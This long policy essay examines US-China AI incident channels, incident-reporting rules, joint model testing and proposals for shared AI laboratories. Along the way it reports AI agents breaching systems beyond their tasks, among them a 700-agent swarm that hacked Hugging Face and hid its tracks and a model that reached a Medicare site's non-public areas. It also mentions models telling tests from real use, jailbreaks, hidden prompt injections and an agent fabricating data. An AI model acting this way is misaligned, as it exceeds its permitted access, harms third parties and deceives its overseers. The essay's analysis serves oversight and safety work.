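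The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. Its analysts read each report and may phone the pilot with questions. They then remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

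Since 2007 airlines have also pooled data from flight recorders through MITRE, a non-profit that runs the system for the aviation agency. An airline can compare its rate of unstable approaches with the industry average but cannot see any particular competitor's rate.

An AI body could copy much of this. It could give the reports to someone with no power to punish, promise leniency for prompt and honest reporting, and show each company only its own figures and the average. Anonymity would be much harder to copy because only a handful of companies build frontier models, while NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from a very large number of pilots and other aviation workers. In April 2026, a report of an unreleased model that had found serious flaws in every major browser would have pointed to Anthropic even with the name removed. The body could wait to publish until three companies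 had reported the same problem. That would work for describing trends but would be too slow for a warning, which would have to go privately to the companies at risk.

The American schemes also depend on a single government's promise not to punish people. Nuclear-plant operators have shared safety information in confidence across hostile borders. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, Western and Soviet operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow. Its teams of foreign engineers visit a plant and report their findings confidentially to the operator. Most operators sell electricity in separate markets, so they have fewer commercial secrets to lose than OpenAI or Moonshot. They also know that a serious accident anywhere can turn the public against all of them. Confidentiality makes them more willing to admit faults, but people who live near a plant usually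 cannot read the engineers' findings.

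## Warning other governments of serious incidents

A government that finds another country's AI system inside its networks may have only hours to work out whether anyone ordered the intrusion, whereas nuclear operators can take weeks to study a fault before they tell each other about it. An incident channel could let the two governments share the facts in time. The United States and China agreed to set one up in September 2026.

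### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments had last held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. More than two years then passed without another meeting. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called this gap remarkable given how fast AI was advancing.

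Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry announced the agreement on 19 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, beef and poultry among the results of the visit but does not mention AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

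On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Bessent did not explain how it would work.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published a short statement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages on AI, which are almost identical. In both, the governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese text uses AI. The White House says both leaders agreed to use the new term, but Beijing's own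 list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not use it. The difference could cause trouble in an emergency, because a translator in Beijing who received an "SI incident" alert might think that someone had built a true superintelligence.

The Chinese list also includes a promise of a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces "as soon as possible". This would be a separate arrangement and would be useful if an AI incident involved weapons.

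In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that some minimum guardrails would be good but he and Xi had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

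A day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go beyond the understanding of November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the agreement in different ways, referring at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to launching a "major military operation". Under the second version, a general could approve an operation and leave the AI to choose every target.

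The table separates what both governments have published from what only American officials have said.

| Point | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Published | Published |
| Channel for incidents | Published | Published |
| Exchanging ways to test models before release | Bessent, 10 November | Not in the September list |
| Minimum guardrails | Trump, 19 November | Not in the Shenzhen summary |
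| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, 20 November | Only a general call for human control of AI |

The last two entries in the Chinese column come from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which does not mention the incident channel either. The omission is weak evidence that China disagrees, since a short summary can leave out things both sides accept, but it means that nobody can yet hold Beijing to the military understanding.

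The dialogue was due to meet in November. Neither Xinhua's summary of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's account in AsiaOne mentions a separate session. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but the remaining issues AsiaOne reports for that meeting are tariffs and the trade truce.

### What a working channel needs

Berkowitz notes that some people compare the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was a teleprinter. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded, and the two governments opened a direct line the next year. They chose typed text because it gives translators time to work and leaves less room for misunderstanding than a conversation.

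The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, an American aircraft carrier sent planes towards the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was joining the war.

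The 1963 agreement left each leader to decide when to send a message. A second agreement, in 1971, required each side to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to war.

Before the Chernobyl disaster, no international rule required governments to warn each other of civil nuclear accidents. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union admitted it only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Governments responded five months later by adopting a convention on early notification, which the United States and China both later joined.

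| What a channel needs | US-Soviet agreements, 1963 and 1971 | Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | US-China AI channel, mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | A possible nuclear explosion that could lead to war | A release of radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for safety there | None published |
| Deadline | Immediately | "Forthwith" | None published |
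| Named staff | Operators on duty day and night | A contact point that is always available | None published |
| Message format | Typed text in the sender's language | A list of facts, including time, place, cause and likely spread | None published |
| Authentication | Secret code tapes, delivered through embassies | Registered national contacts | None published |
| Agreed response | None; leaders decide | Prompt answers to an affected country's questions, where practicable | None published |

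EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Officials may have settled some of this in private.

Defining which incidents require a notice is the hardest part. If the definition is too broad, duty officers will get so many notices that they stop reading them carefully, and if it is too narrow, the line will never be used. The nuclear convention is a good model because its test is whether another country could be affected. An AI version might require a notice when an AI system has been stolen or has acted outside its operators' control, but only if the incident may harm people or computers in another country or lead officials there to mistake it for an attack.

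An incident from June 2026 shows how such a rule would work. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The rule would require the United States to warn Australia, but a channel between the United States and China would not reach Australia. The nuclear convention avoids this gap by requiring notice to every country that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. A model's attempt to escape in a sealed laboratory test would not meet the rule's conditions, but other developers should still hear about it by a slower route.

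Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models. This does not work well for open-weight models, because a developer cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent complained about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use, but Beijing would often have nothing to report about them. Governments should therefore also use the channel to ask each other questions.

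**The deadline** also needs more thought than it did in the nuclear agreements, because a reactor fire is obvious within minutes, whereas a company may need days to discover what its agents did. One solution would be to require a first notice within six hours of officials seriously suspecting an incident, even if most of the answers are "not yet known", and daily updates until the incident is over.

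The staff who handle warnings need technical knowledge and authority. Lim and Kok recall that after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that unless agencies on both sides can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action, support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The Treasury leads the talks for the United States, but the government's main testers of AI models work at CAISI, in the Commerce Department. A duty officer would need to reach the Treasury and CAISI at night, along with someone who can speak for the president.

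Authentication matters more than it used to, because AI can imitate a minister's voice, and a model that has broken into a government network might be able to send messages from it. Carrying secret codes by hand, as governments did in the Cold War, is still a good practice. The channel's equipment should also stay off the internet so that the incident cannot disable it.

The response can be simple. The receiving government could promise to confirm receipt, share whatever its own investigators have found, and keep the notice private for a few days. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a similar communication line for cyber incidents. In October 2016 the United States used it to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Since a line meant to prevent misunderstandings can also carry accusations, its users should agree beforehand on how to answer them.

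### Reports that stop at the border

A government can warn others only about incidents it knows of, and the company that runs a model will usually know first. Several jurisdictions already require some kind of report. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, shows companies how to meet their duties under the AI Act. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, is binding. China's rules of November 2025 cover cybersecurity incidents in general.

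| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code | Other serious harm | 15 days | The EU's AI Office |
| California | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's emergency office, or a suitable authority in urgent cases |
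| China | Significant cyber incident affecting critical infrastructure | 1 hour | The sector's regulator and the police |
| China | Significant cyber incident on other networks | 4 hours | The provincial internet regulator |

The Western deadlines suit regulators who want to learn from an incident. They are too slow for an emergency warning, since a rival could discover a break-in and retaliate within five days. China's deadlines are much shorter, but they apply to the organisation whose network is affected, so a Chinese developer whose model had attacked somebody else's network would not have to report under them.

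California's definition is also narrow. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without hurting anyone, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state might therefore never learn of a large break-in that injured nobody, though the EU code would probably treat it as a serious cybersecurity breach.

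Governments cannot easily share these reports with other countries. The AI Act lets the European Commission share confidential information only with foreign regulators with which it has a confidentiality agreement. California's law allows officials to pass incident reports to the federal government and other state bodies, but does not mention foreign governments. Chinese rules from 2021 forbid giving details of an unpublished software flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker.

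These restrictions protect trade secrets and keep attackers from learning about flaws, so removing them would be a mistake. Governments could write a separate, much shorter notice for other governments. They would also need to require companies to call a national duty officer within hours, well before the full report is due. Without this requirement, an American officer might learn about an incident from a Chinese complaint. Lim and Kok call the absence of private companies a key gap in the plan for the channel.

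### A first notice about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, the site that hosts open models, according to Lim and Kok. Their newspaper had also reported that the agents tried to cover their tracks. If the US-China channel had already existed, Washington would have had good reason to use it, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all distribute models through the site.

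The following outline of a first notice uses only those facts and leaves the rest for officials to fill in.

| Subject | What the notice would include | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The event | AI agents run by an American company have broken into Hugging Face's systems | How they got in, while others could still use the same route |
| Intent | No American agency ordered or knew of it, if officials have confirmed this | The full instructions the company gave the agents |
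| Present state | Whether the agents are still active, and when the company stopped them | How the company monitors its agents |
| Chinese interests | Whether they reached Chinese companies' accounts or files, or "not yet known" | Other customers' data |
| Protection | The hours and internet addresses to look for in security records | The model's size, training and test scores |
| Follow-up | A named officer and the time of the next message | Guesses about the cause |

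It is hard to decide whether a warning should include the exact number of agents. The number would help investigators judge whether they had found them all, but a rival could also learn from it how many agents an American company can run together. For a first warning, "a large number" might be enough.

Suppose no notice arrives. Engineers at a Chinese company discover that someone has been inside its Hugging Face account and trace the activity to computers in the United States. They find hundreds of coordinated intruders who worked quickly and deleted the evidence. People who do this have usually planned the operation and know it is wrong. An intelligence agency that wanted to hide a flaw in Chinese models before millions of people downloaded them might behave similarly. Chinese officials already feared that the United States would use Mythos against Chinese software, so they could easily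 have concluded that an attack had begun. A scholar at Tsinghua University, quoted in the newsletter AI Safety China, warns of this kind of mistake, in which one country takes another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so a notice is more believable if it includes details the other side can check. If it lists the addresses the agents used and the hour when the company shut them down, Chinese engineers can check their own records to see whether activity from those addresses stopped at that hour. Hugging Face could also confirm the account. Soviet forces in the Mediterranean could similarly check Johnson's 1967 message by watching where the American planes went.

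A warning is also more credible if it arrives before the Chinese company has noticed anything, because the same words two days later look like an excuse.

### Whether either side would use it

Governments do not like to admit that they have lost control of something. The Soviet Union kept quiet about Chernobyl until radiation reached Sweden, and an AI company's home government might be just as embarrassed by a serious incident. A government gains little by hiding a break-in if the victim is likely to find the intruder anyway. It will be much more tempted to stay silent when the other country cannot detect the incident, for example when criminals have stolen a model's weights. A warning channel will therefore probably work better for break-ins than for thefts, even though a theft could do more damage in the long run.

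Either government could also use a notice as propaganda. Both already treat talk of AI's dangers as a move in the race. In September Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive of fearmongering to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews. China, for example, would be tempted to publicise a notice about runaway American agents. But a government that publicised a private warning could not expect another, and it would gain only a few days of headlines, since many large incidents become public within weeks anyway.

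The way Americans defend the talks may add to Chinese suspicion. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, argued in July that dialogue shows Washington where Chinese AI is going and where it is vulnerable, and she mentioned exploiting those vulnerabilities. Her argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it gives a Chinese official who reads it a good reason to say as little as possible. This is another reason to keep the emergency line separate from the wider dialogue and to limit it to facts that the other side needs to protect itself.

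The channel does not commit anyone to slow down. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that it would do little to reduce competition. The White House does not want it to. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The nuclear hotline did not slow the nuclear arms race either, and the combined American and Soviet arsenals kept growing for more than twenty years after 1963. The hotline was still worth having because it made an accidental war less likely. An AI channel could do the same, and leaders who know they will hear about accidents have one less reason to assume the worst about a rival.

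Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks the two countries can begin without trusting each other, since they only have to accept that both are vulnerable. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, expects substantive cooperation only after they have built trust. They could probably set up a basic alert line without trust, but would probably need it for anything that requires a government to reveal how its models work.

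The two governments could test the line fairly easily. The scholar quoted by AI Safety China suggests joint or parallel exercises with imaginary incidents. The operators of the 1963 hotline tested it every hour, and the Americans often sent passages from literature. An unannounced drill at three in the morning, with an invented break-in and a six-hour deadline, would show whether anyone answers, whether they understand the message and how long they need to get permission to reply.

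## Testing models and doing research together

A warning line helps only after an AI system has gone wrong. Governments can also look for dangers together beforehand by reviewing the published evidence, running the same tests on the same models, or doing the research in a shared laboratory. A review requires little of governments and leaves their national programmes unchanged. A shared laboratory could replace some of those programmes, so its supporters expect it to slow the race most, but governments would have to give up far more to create one.

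### Reviewing the evidence

In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The summit led to a regular scientific report on the risks. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out in February 2026.

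Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, leads a team of more than 30 writers. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The report then goes to companies, civil-society groups and a panel of experts nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. The writers decide which comments to accept. The panel gives only technical advice, and the report recommends no policies.

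China nominated a panel member, and two scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing were senior advisers. The United States backed the first edition and commented on drafts of the second, but declined to support the final version and did not explain why. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed a draft, but the list of industry reviewers includes no Chinese developer. The British government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

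The usual comparison is with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries governments approve line by line. Experts at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw the appeal of a similar body for AI, but noted that the IPCC's search for consensus exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. Bengio's report is independent, so governments cannot delete sentences from it, but they have not committed themselves to its contents either.

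*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a body that companies would trust with detailed confidential information. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt were among the co-authors. The panel would have had no power to regulate. Its first task would have been to establish facts about what AI can do and where it is heading. Bengio's report is similarly independent but mostly has to rely on what researchers and companies choose to publish.

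The report can therefore help settle whether there is good public evidence for a danger. The 2026 edition found, for example, that testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use. An American and a Chinese official could both rely on that finding without trusting each other's laboratories. The report cannot show who is ahead or what an unreleased model can do, and it goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition appeared two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

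### From Bletchley to a testing network

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to work towards a network of such institutes. The network began work that November with ten members. In a mission statement published by NIST, the American standards agency, the members promised "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks".

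Political support for safety then weakened. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Axios, 2025). The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which called for inclusive, ethical and safe AI, according to Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It*. Britain did not sign it either. India hosted the next summit in February 2026. By that summer, several forums were competing. Brookings (2026) listed a G7 meeting with AI executives at the leaders' table and a United Nations dialogue for all 193 member states, both within about six weeks.

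The network survived by concentrating on measurement. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out the word "safety". NIST (2026) said in February that CAISI, the American member, would use the network to advocate for US interests.

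Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China had still not joined when the network met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Chinese institutions set up their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025. Chinese experts also work with foreign ones on Bengio's report, in the Singapore meetings and in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists.

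### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The third had two parts, which appear separately in the table.

| Exercise | Who ran the models | What they tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October to November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 on mathematics, reading, and general knowledge in 14 languages | Teams had to write down many small choices to compare results |
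| Languages, published June 2025 | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated some tests | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable |
| Agents: fraud and leaks, published July 2025 | Singapore; France and Korea tried variations | Two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages | The models passed 46% and 23% of tasks |
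| Agents: hacking, published July 2025 | Britain, the EU, Australia | Two open models on 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each | The choice of test mattered more than the settings |

According to NIST, the teams ran the pilot to learn how to test models jointly, and they knew that two of the tests were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones.

The language exercise tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in Telugu or Kiswahili as in English. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English ones. Models did worst at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of these attempts acceptably. Privacy safeguards, however, were weaker in English than in several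 other languages.

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, also checked whether another AI model could mark the answers. The AI marker disagreed with human markers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. In one case, a user asked whether someone could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model being tested gave practical advice and added a warning about the law. The AI marker accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human rejected it because the advice helped the user invade someone's privacy.

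Countries may also disagree about what counts as harm. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some of the prompts no longer described anything illegal. An American and a Chinese institute would face this problem with questions about politics or privacy, but would find it easier to agree on whether a model can help make a nerve agent.

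The fraud and leaks exercise gave each agent software tools and a task. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent, but a web page or file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found much lower pass rates than in the language exercise. These rates overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or using a tool badly. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed in one of these ways. A few agents noticed that they were in a simulation, and one made up personal data for a false application while saying that people should use "such simulations responsibly".

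The hacking tests are the most useful for rivals who want to compare scores. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, hardly helped. But on about half of one set of 79 tasks, a model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Suppose a model solves a task once in every five attempts on average. If two institutes try once each, there is a 32% chance that only one of them will report that the model can do it. If each makes ten attempts and treats one success as enough, the chance of disagreement falls to 19%, and each has an 89% chance of discovering the ability. Two governments that had not agreed on the number of attempts could accuse each other of cheating when both were honest.

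The institutes mostly divided the work rather than repeating it, so the exercises are better evidence of differences between languages than of whether two countries would get the same score. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in all three. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's staff translated and marked answers in the second exercise and wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools in the third, but there is no record of them running a model. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in a test does not give a country authority over it. China would have the same objection if it joined a test that ran only on British or Singaporean computers, so each side would need to be able to repeat the whole test itself.

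So far the network has produced common methods more than reassurance. The United States is a member but does not appear among the participants in the second and third exercises, although the hacking tests used software that CAISI had adapted. At least five of the seven models were open-weight, so anyone could already examine them, and the later reports do not identify which model got which score. The network's first guide to good practice, finished in July 2026, could still help if rivals later agree to test something more sensitive. Canada's institute, which has worked on what such testers should publish, favours openness about methods but would withhold biological, chemical and hacking test questions and details of successful jailbreaks.

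### What CERN, ITER and Intelsat shared

Governments could go further and pool the research itself. People who propose this for AI usually point to one of three earlier projects. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, opened in 1954. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in France that grew out of a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Intelsat, founded in 1964, ran the first worldwide communications satellite system.

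| Project | What members pooled | How they shared control | What continued outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Money, in proportion to national income, for accelerators no member could afford alone | One vote for each member state | National laboratories, including larger American ones at first |
| ITER | Mostly parts that each member makes at home; Europe bears about 45% of the cost and six others about 9% each | A council in which major decisions need broad agreement | National and private fusion programmes |
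| Intelsat | Capital for satellites, and the profits from them | Votes in proportion to investment; the United States began with 61% | A Soviet-led satellite system, and military satellites |

None of these projects ended a race for power. CERN's founding treaty excludes military work and requires the organization to publish its results, so members had little to fear from one another. Even so, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. ITER shows that China, Russia and the United States can build something very complicated together. In 2006 its members expected to start experiments around 2016, but the schedule published in 2024 puts the start in 2034. Part of the delay comes from dividing the manufacturing so that every member's industry learns how to make the parts. Spreading knowledge this way is useful in fusion energy, but it would defeat the purpose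 of a project meant to contain dangerous AI.

Intelsat is a closer match because the technology was profitable and one country was far ahead. The Americans offered other countries a share of the business, which gave those countries less reason to build their own systems. The founders began with an interim agreement and negotiated the permanent one after the first satellites were working. By 1973 no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board.

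American control still caused resentment. In the early 1970s France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch their own satellite, Symphonie. The United States agreed on condition that the satellite would not compete with Intelsat. This helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane, which later took much of the commercial launch market. If an AI project used its control of advanced chips in the same way, the countries it shut out could respond by making their own chips.

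### The plan to put atomic research under one authority

The closest anyone has come to planning a laboratory that replaces its rivals was in 1946. A committee led by Dean Acheson of the US State Department asked a group of experts under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, how to control atomic energy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, did much of the group's thinking.

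The experts worried that if every country could mine uranium and run its own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to judge whether each plant had a peaceful purpose, and a country could switch to making bombs later. They therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and carry out all the dangerous work. Countries could run only safer facilities, under licence. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant would then have proof of a violation without knowing anyone's intentions. The Authority would also do research on atomic explosives, because otherwise it might not recognise a new way of making them. Its plants would be spread across many countries, so no government could gain a monopoly by seizing those on its own soil.

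Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was in place. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with countries first banning atomic weapons and destroying those they had. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet agreement the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

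Historians disagree about whether Baruch's changes made the plan fail. Acheson thought they were a mistake, but Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and was unlikely to let foreigners own plants in his country. Both versions of the plan had the same basic weakness, because they required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its work on a bomb while Americans still knew how to make one. A Chinese government would face a similar choice today if the United States offered to pool AI research only after reaching superintelligence.

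The Authority's safeguards would also work less well for AI. A government that seized an enrichment plant would have needed months to make bombs, and everyone would have known about the seizure. Someone who copied a model's weights could use them the same day without anybody noticing.

### Proposals for a joint AI laboratory

In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint for an institution where European researchers and some trusted partners would build capable and trustworthy general-purpose AI. It would cost roughly €30 billion to €35 billion in the first three years. European leaders have used the name "CERN for AI" for smaller projects, such as a scheme to support AI in science that the European Commission launched in November 2025 with about €107 million in initial funding.

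Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much stricter body in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and it would work under very strong security. Its members would ban such work everywhere else, though companies could still make narrower systems. The proposal sets aside whether governments would accept the ban.

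Belfield favours a partnership between the United States, its allies and their companies. He estimated in 2024 that by 2030 one frontier training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-4 did and need five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. That would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so few competitors could afford it alone. His partnership would start with a pilot project, grow if the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

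In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research non-profit, proposed an American-led international company, modelled on Intelsat, to build AGI. Countries that invested would receive votes and a share of the benefits. The United States might accept this because it would keep the largest say, and other countries might accept because they could otherwise get nothing.

A group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and Andrew Yao, made a different proposal at a meeting in Venice in 2024. They called for global funds to pay for independent research on safety and on ways to check that agreements are kept. The funds would eventually grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. Gardels reprints their call in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

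| Proposal | Budget | Who would hold the weights | How it would reduce racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| European CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years | The laboratory | Safer methods that others could adopt; no limit on rivals |
| MAGIC | None stated | The consortium | A worldwide ban on competing projects |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 | The partnership, in secure facilities | It would absorb allied projects, then negotiate with adversaries |
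| Intelsat-style company | Investments by members | The company, under American leadership | Rivals would gain more by joining than by competing |
| Safety and verification funds | Up to a third of AI research and development | No new frontier model needed | Better ways to make systems safe and check promises |

### Whether joining forces would slow the race

A joint laboratory reduces the number of competitors only if its members close their own projects. A model by Armstrong and colleagues illustrates how much this could matter. In one case, each team knows only its own capability, skill counts for a good deal (μ = 3) and enmity is high (e = 1). With three or more teams, each sets its safety at its capability divided by the number of teams, n. The winner's average capability is 3n/(n + 1), so the average risk of disaster is 1 − 3/(n + 1). This formula does not hold for two teams, because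 safety cannot exceed 1, and a team with no rivals chooses full safety.

| Number of teams | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 50% |

If two of four teams merge, the risk falls from 40% to 25%. If a new European laboratory enters a two-team race as an equal, the risk rises from 15% to 25%. MAGIC would bring it to zero, but only because a team without rivals is assumed to be perfectly careful in the model. The Manhattan Project began as a race with Germany, yet it did not slow down after Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project for that reason. A joint laboratory would also have impatient member governments, each of which might want results before its next election.

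Supporters of a European laboratory could reply that it would start too far behind to frighten anyone, and that its aim is to make AI more trustworthy. The first claim is believable at €35 billion, since the big American technology companies together plan to spend many times that in a single year. But a laboratory that small could not replace those companies either, and if it caught up it would become another competitor.

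Pooling research can also spread the ability to compete. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriched uranium. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. An AI researcher could memorise an algorithmic insight and leave with it. MAGIC and Belfield's partnership would rely on strong security. A few facilities would be easier to guard than a dozen companies, but concentrating the work in them would also bring the most valuable secrets together, where staff from several countries would have access to them.

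Belfield mainly argues that his partnership should be judged against projects run by one government or a few technology companies, not against an ideal world without a race. He thinks a joint project would be more legitimate than those and less open to misuse. This is plausible for allies, whose separate projects would otherwise compete. The plan is much less reassuring for China, because agreements with adversaries come last. Until then, China would see its strongest rivals combining their money and chips, and would have good reason to speed up. Belfield also accepts that his plan would make less sense if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed.

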